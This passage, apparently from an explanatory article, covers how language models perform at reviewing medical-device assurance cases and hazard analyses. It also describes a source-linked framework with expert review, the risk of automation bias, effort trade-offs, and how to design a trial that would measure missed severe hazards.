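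One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when its instructions included steps to follow and a worked example. Even with those instructions, its reviews scored only 3 for usefulness when the task was to criticise the argument itself. The ratings are one person's opinion, and newer models would probably score better.

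The models also marked the quality of each assurance case. Their average marks were similar, but they rarely agreed on individual cases. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored below 0 in nine of 12 comparisons and never above 0.15. A company could therefore get a different mark by choosing a different model.

The painkiller pump's case included a claim that the danger of giving too much of the drug had been dealt with, but no argument or evidence supported it. DeepSeek-R1 identified this gap. Gemini 2.0 Flash did too, but it also wrongly flagged the claim about giving too little, which did have evidence. The two claims had the same label, G3, which seems to have caused the error. All four models missed some unsupported claims and some duplicate labels.

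A short, ordinary program can find both kinds of fault every time by listing each label that occurs twice and each claim with nothing beneath it. A model is worth adding for questions that the program cannot answer, such as whether a test at room temperature supports a claim about a pump left in a hot car. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so their study cannot show what share the models found.

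### Linking each draft item to a source

Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering. Of these, 38 relied mainly on writing good instructions for the model. Models produced useful suggestions quickly, but they missed rare hazards, repeated themselves and proposed weak safeguards. Only a few of the papers dealt directly with medical devices.

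In August 2026, the team, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, proposed a framework in which the model never produces a finished analysis. It produces individual items, each with a record of where it came from. Suppose a company changes how its infusion pump detects a blocked tube:

1. The system retrieves the related requirements, earlier risk analyses, test results and complaints, each with its version number.
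2. The model proposes an item, for example that a delayed alarm may leave the patient with too little of the drug.
3. The item lists its sources, its reasoning and its assumptions, such as that nurses rely mainly on the alarm.
4. Further checks flag weak evidence, contradictions and possible duplicates.
5. A qualified expert reads the sources, then accepts, rejects, edits, merges or splits the item and records why.
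6. If a source later changes, the system finds the affected items and sends them back to an expert.

In the team's example, the expert merges the item with an existing entry on blocked tubes, because the new alarm timing is another cause of a hazard the company already knew about. The model's severity and probability scores also remain proposals until an expert approves them, so people still make the judgements that ISO 14971 requires.

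The links would make unsupported statements much easier to catch, because the expert could open the source. They would also have helped with line B if the item had cited the winter rating and its date. They help less with omissions. The framework includes a systematic search for rare hazards and hazards that arise from interactions, but its developers do not claim that it can prove a list complete.

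Expert review may also go wrong in ways that neither the expert nor the model would cause alone. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, from a different Fraunhofer institute, applies STPA to the engineer and the model as one system and separates risks in the tool's behaviour from risks in the interaction. For example, a model might list 40 hazards for a pump but omit slow blockages, which is a failure of the tool. If an engineer who would have thought of slow blockages sees 40 sensible entries and stops looking, that is a failure of the interaction, a form of automation bias. *Culture Clashes* warns of the opposite mistake, unwarranted rejection, in which engineers dismiss a useful tool and perhaps also a hazard it found that they had missed.

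Engineers can reduce the first risk by completing their own list before they see the model's, and then using the model only to add to it. The model's omissions then matter much less, unless engineers start to put less effort into their own lists. But this saves no drafting time and adds the work of reviewing the model's suggestions.

### Measuring saved effort and lost hazards

Graydon and Lehman doubt that automating the typing saves much, though cost was a motive in six of the 14 works they examined. Suppose a hazard analysis takes 40 hours, including 10 to write it up. If a model removes those 10 hours but produces 200 entries that each take an expert four minutes to check, the analysis takes about three hours longer. The company saves time only if the model also shortens the search for information or if the expert checks less carefully, and less careful checking would defeat the purpose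 of the analysis.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues have not yet tested their framework, but they describe how they would. They would use at least two devices whose documents are not public, so that a model cannot have seen the answers in training. Experts would prepare reference analyses and record where they disagree. The team would then measure how many of the experts' items the framework finds, how many of its items are correct, duplicated or unsupported, and how long the review takes. They would count a longer list of hazards as a success only if the review or the evidence also improved.

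This plan compares the full framework with simpler ways of using a model. To show that a model saves effort, a trial also needs engineers who work without one. Graydon and Lehman suggest also comparing against engineers who have a checklist of common defeaters or patterns of argument. A checklist is cheaper than a model and its advice stays the same from day to day, so it would be preferable if it helped as much.

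The trial should count severe hazards separately, because an average over all hazards can hide the fact that engineers missed a rare and deadly one. It also has to be large. Suppose engineers working alone find 90 percent of the severe hazards in a set of test systems, and a company wants 95 percent confidence that using a model does not reduce this to 85 percent or less. If the model makes no difference, each group would need to look for about 445 severe hazards to have an 80 percent chance of reaching that confidence. With 15 severe hazards per system, that is about 30 systems for each group, and more if engineers who miss one hazard in a system tend to miss others. Companies could share the cost by pooling analyses of older products, whose accident and complaint records reveal some of the hazards that the original engineers missed.
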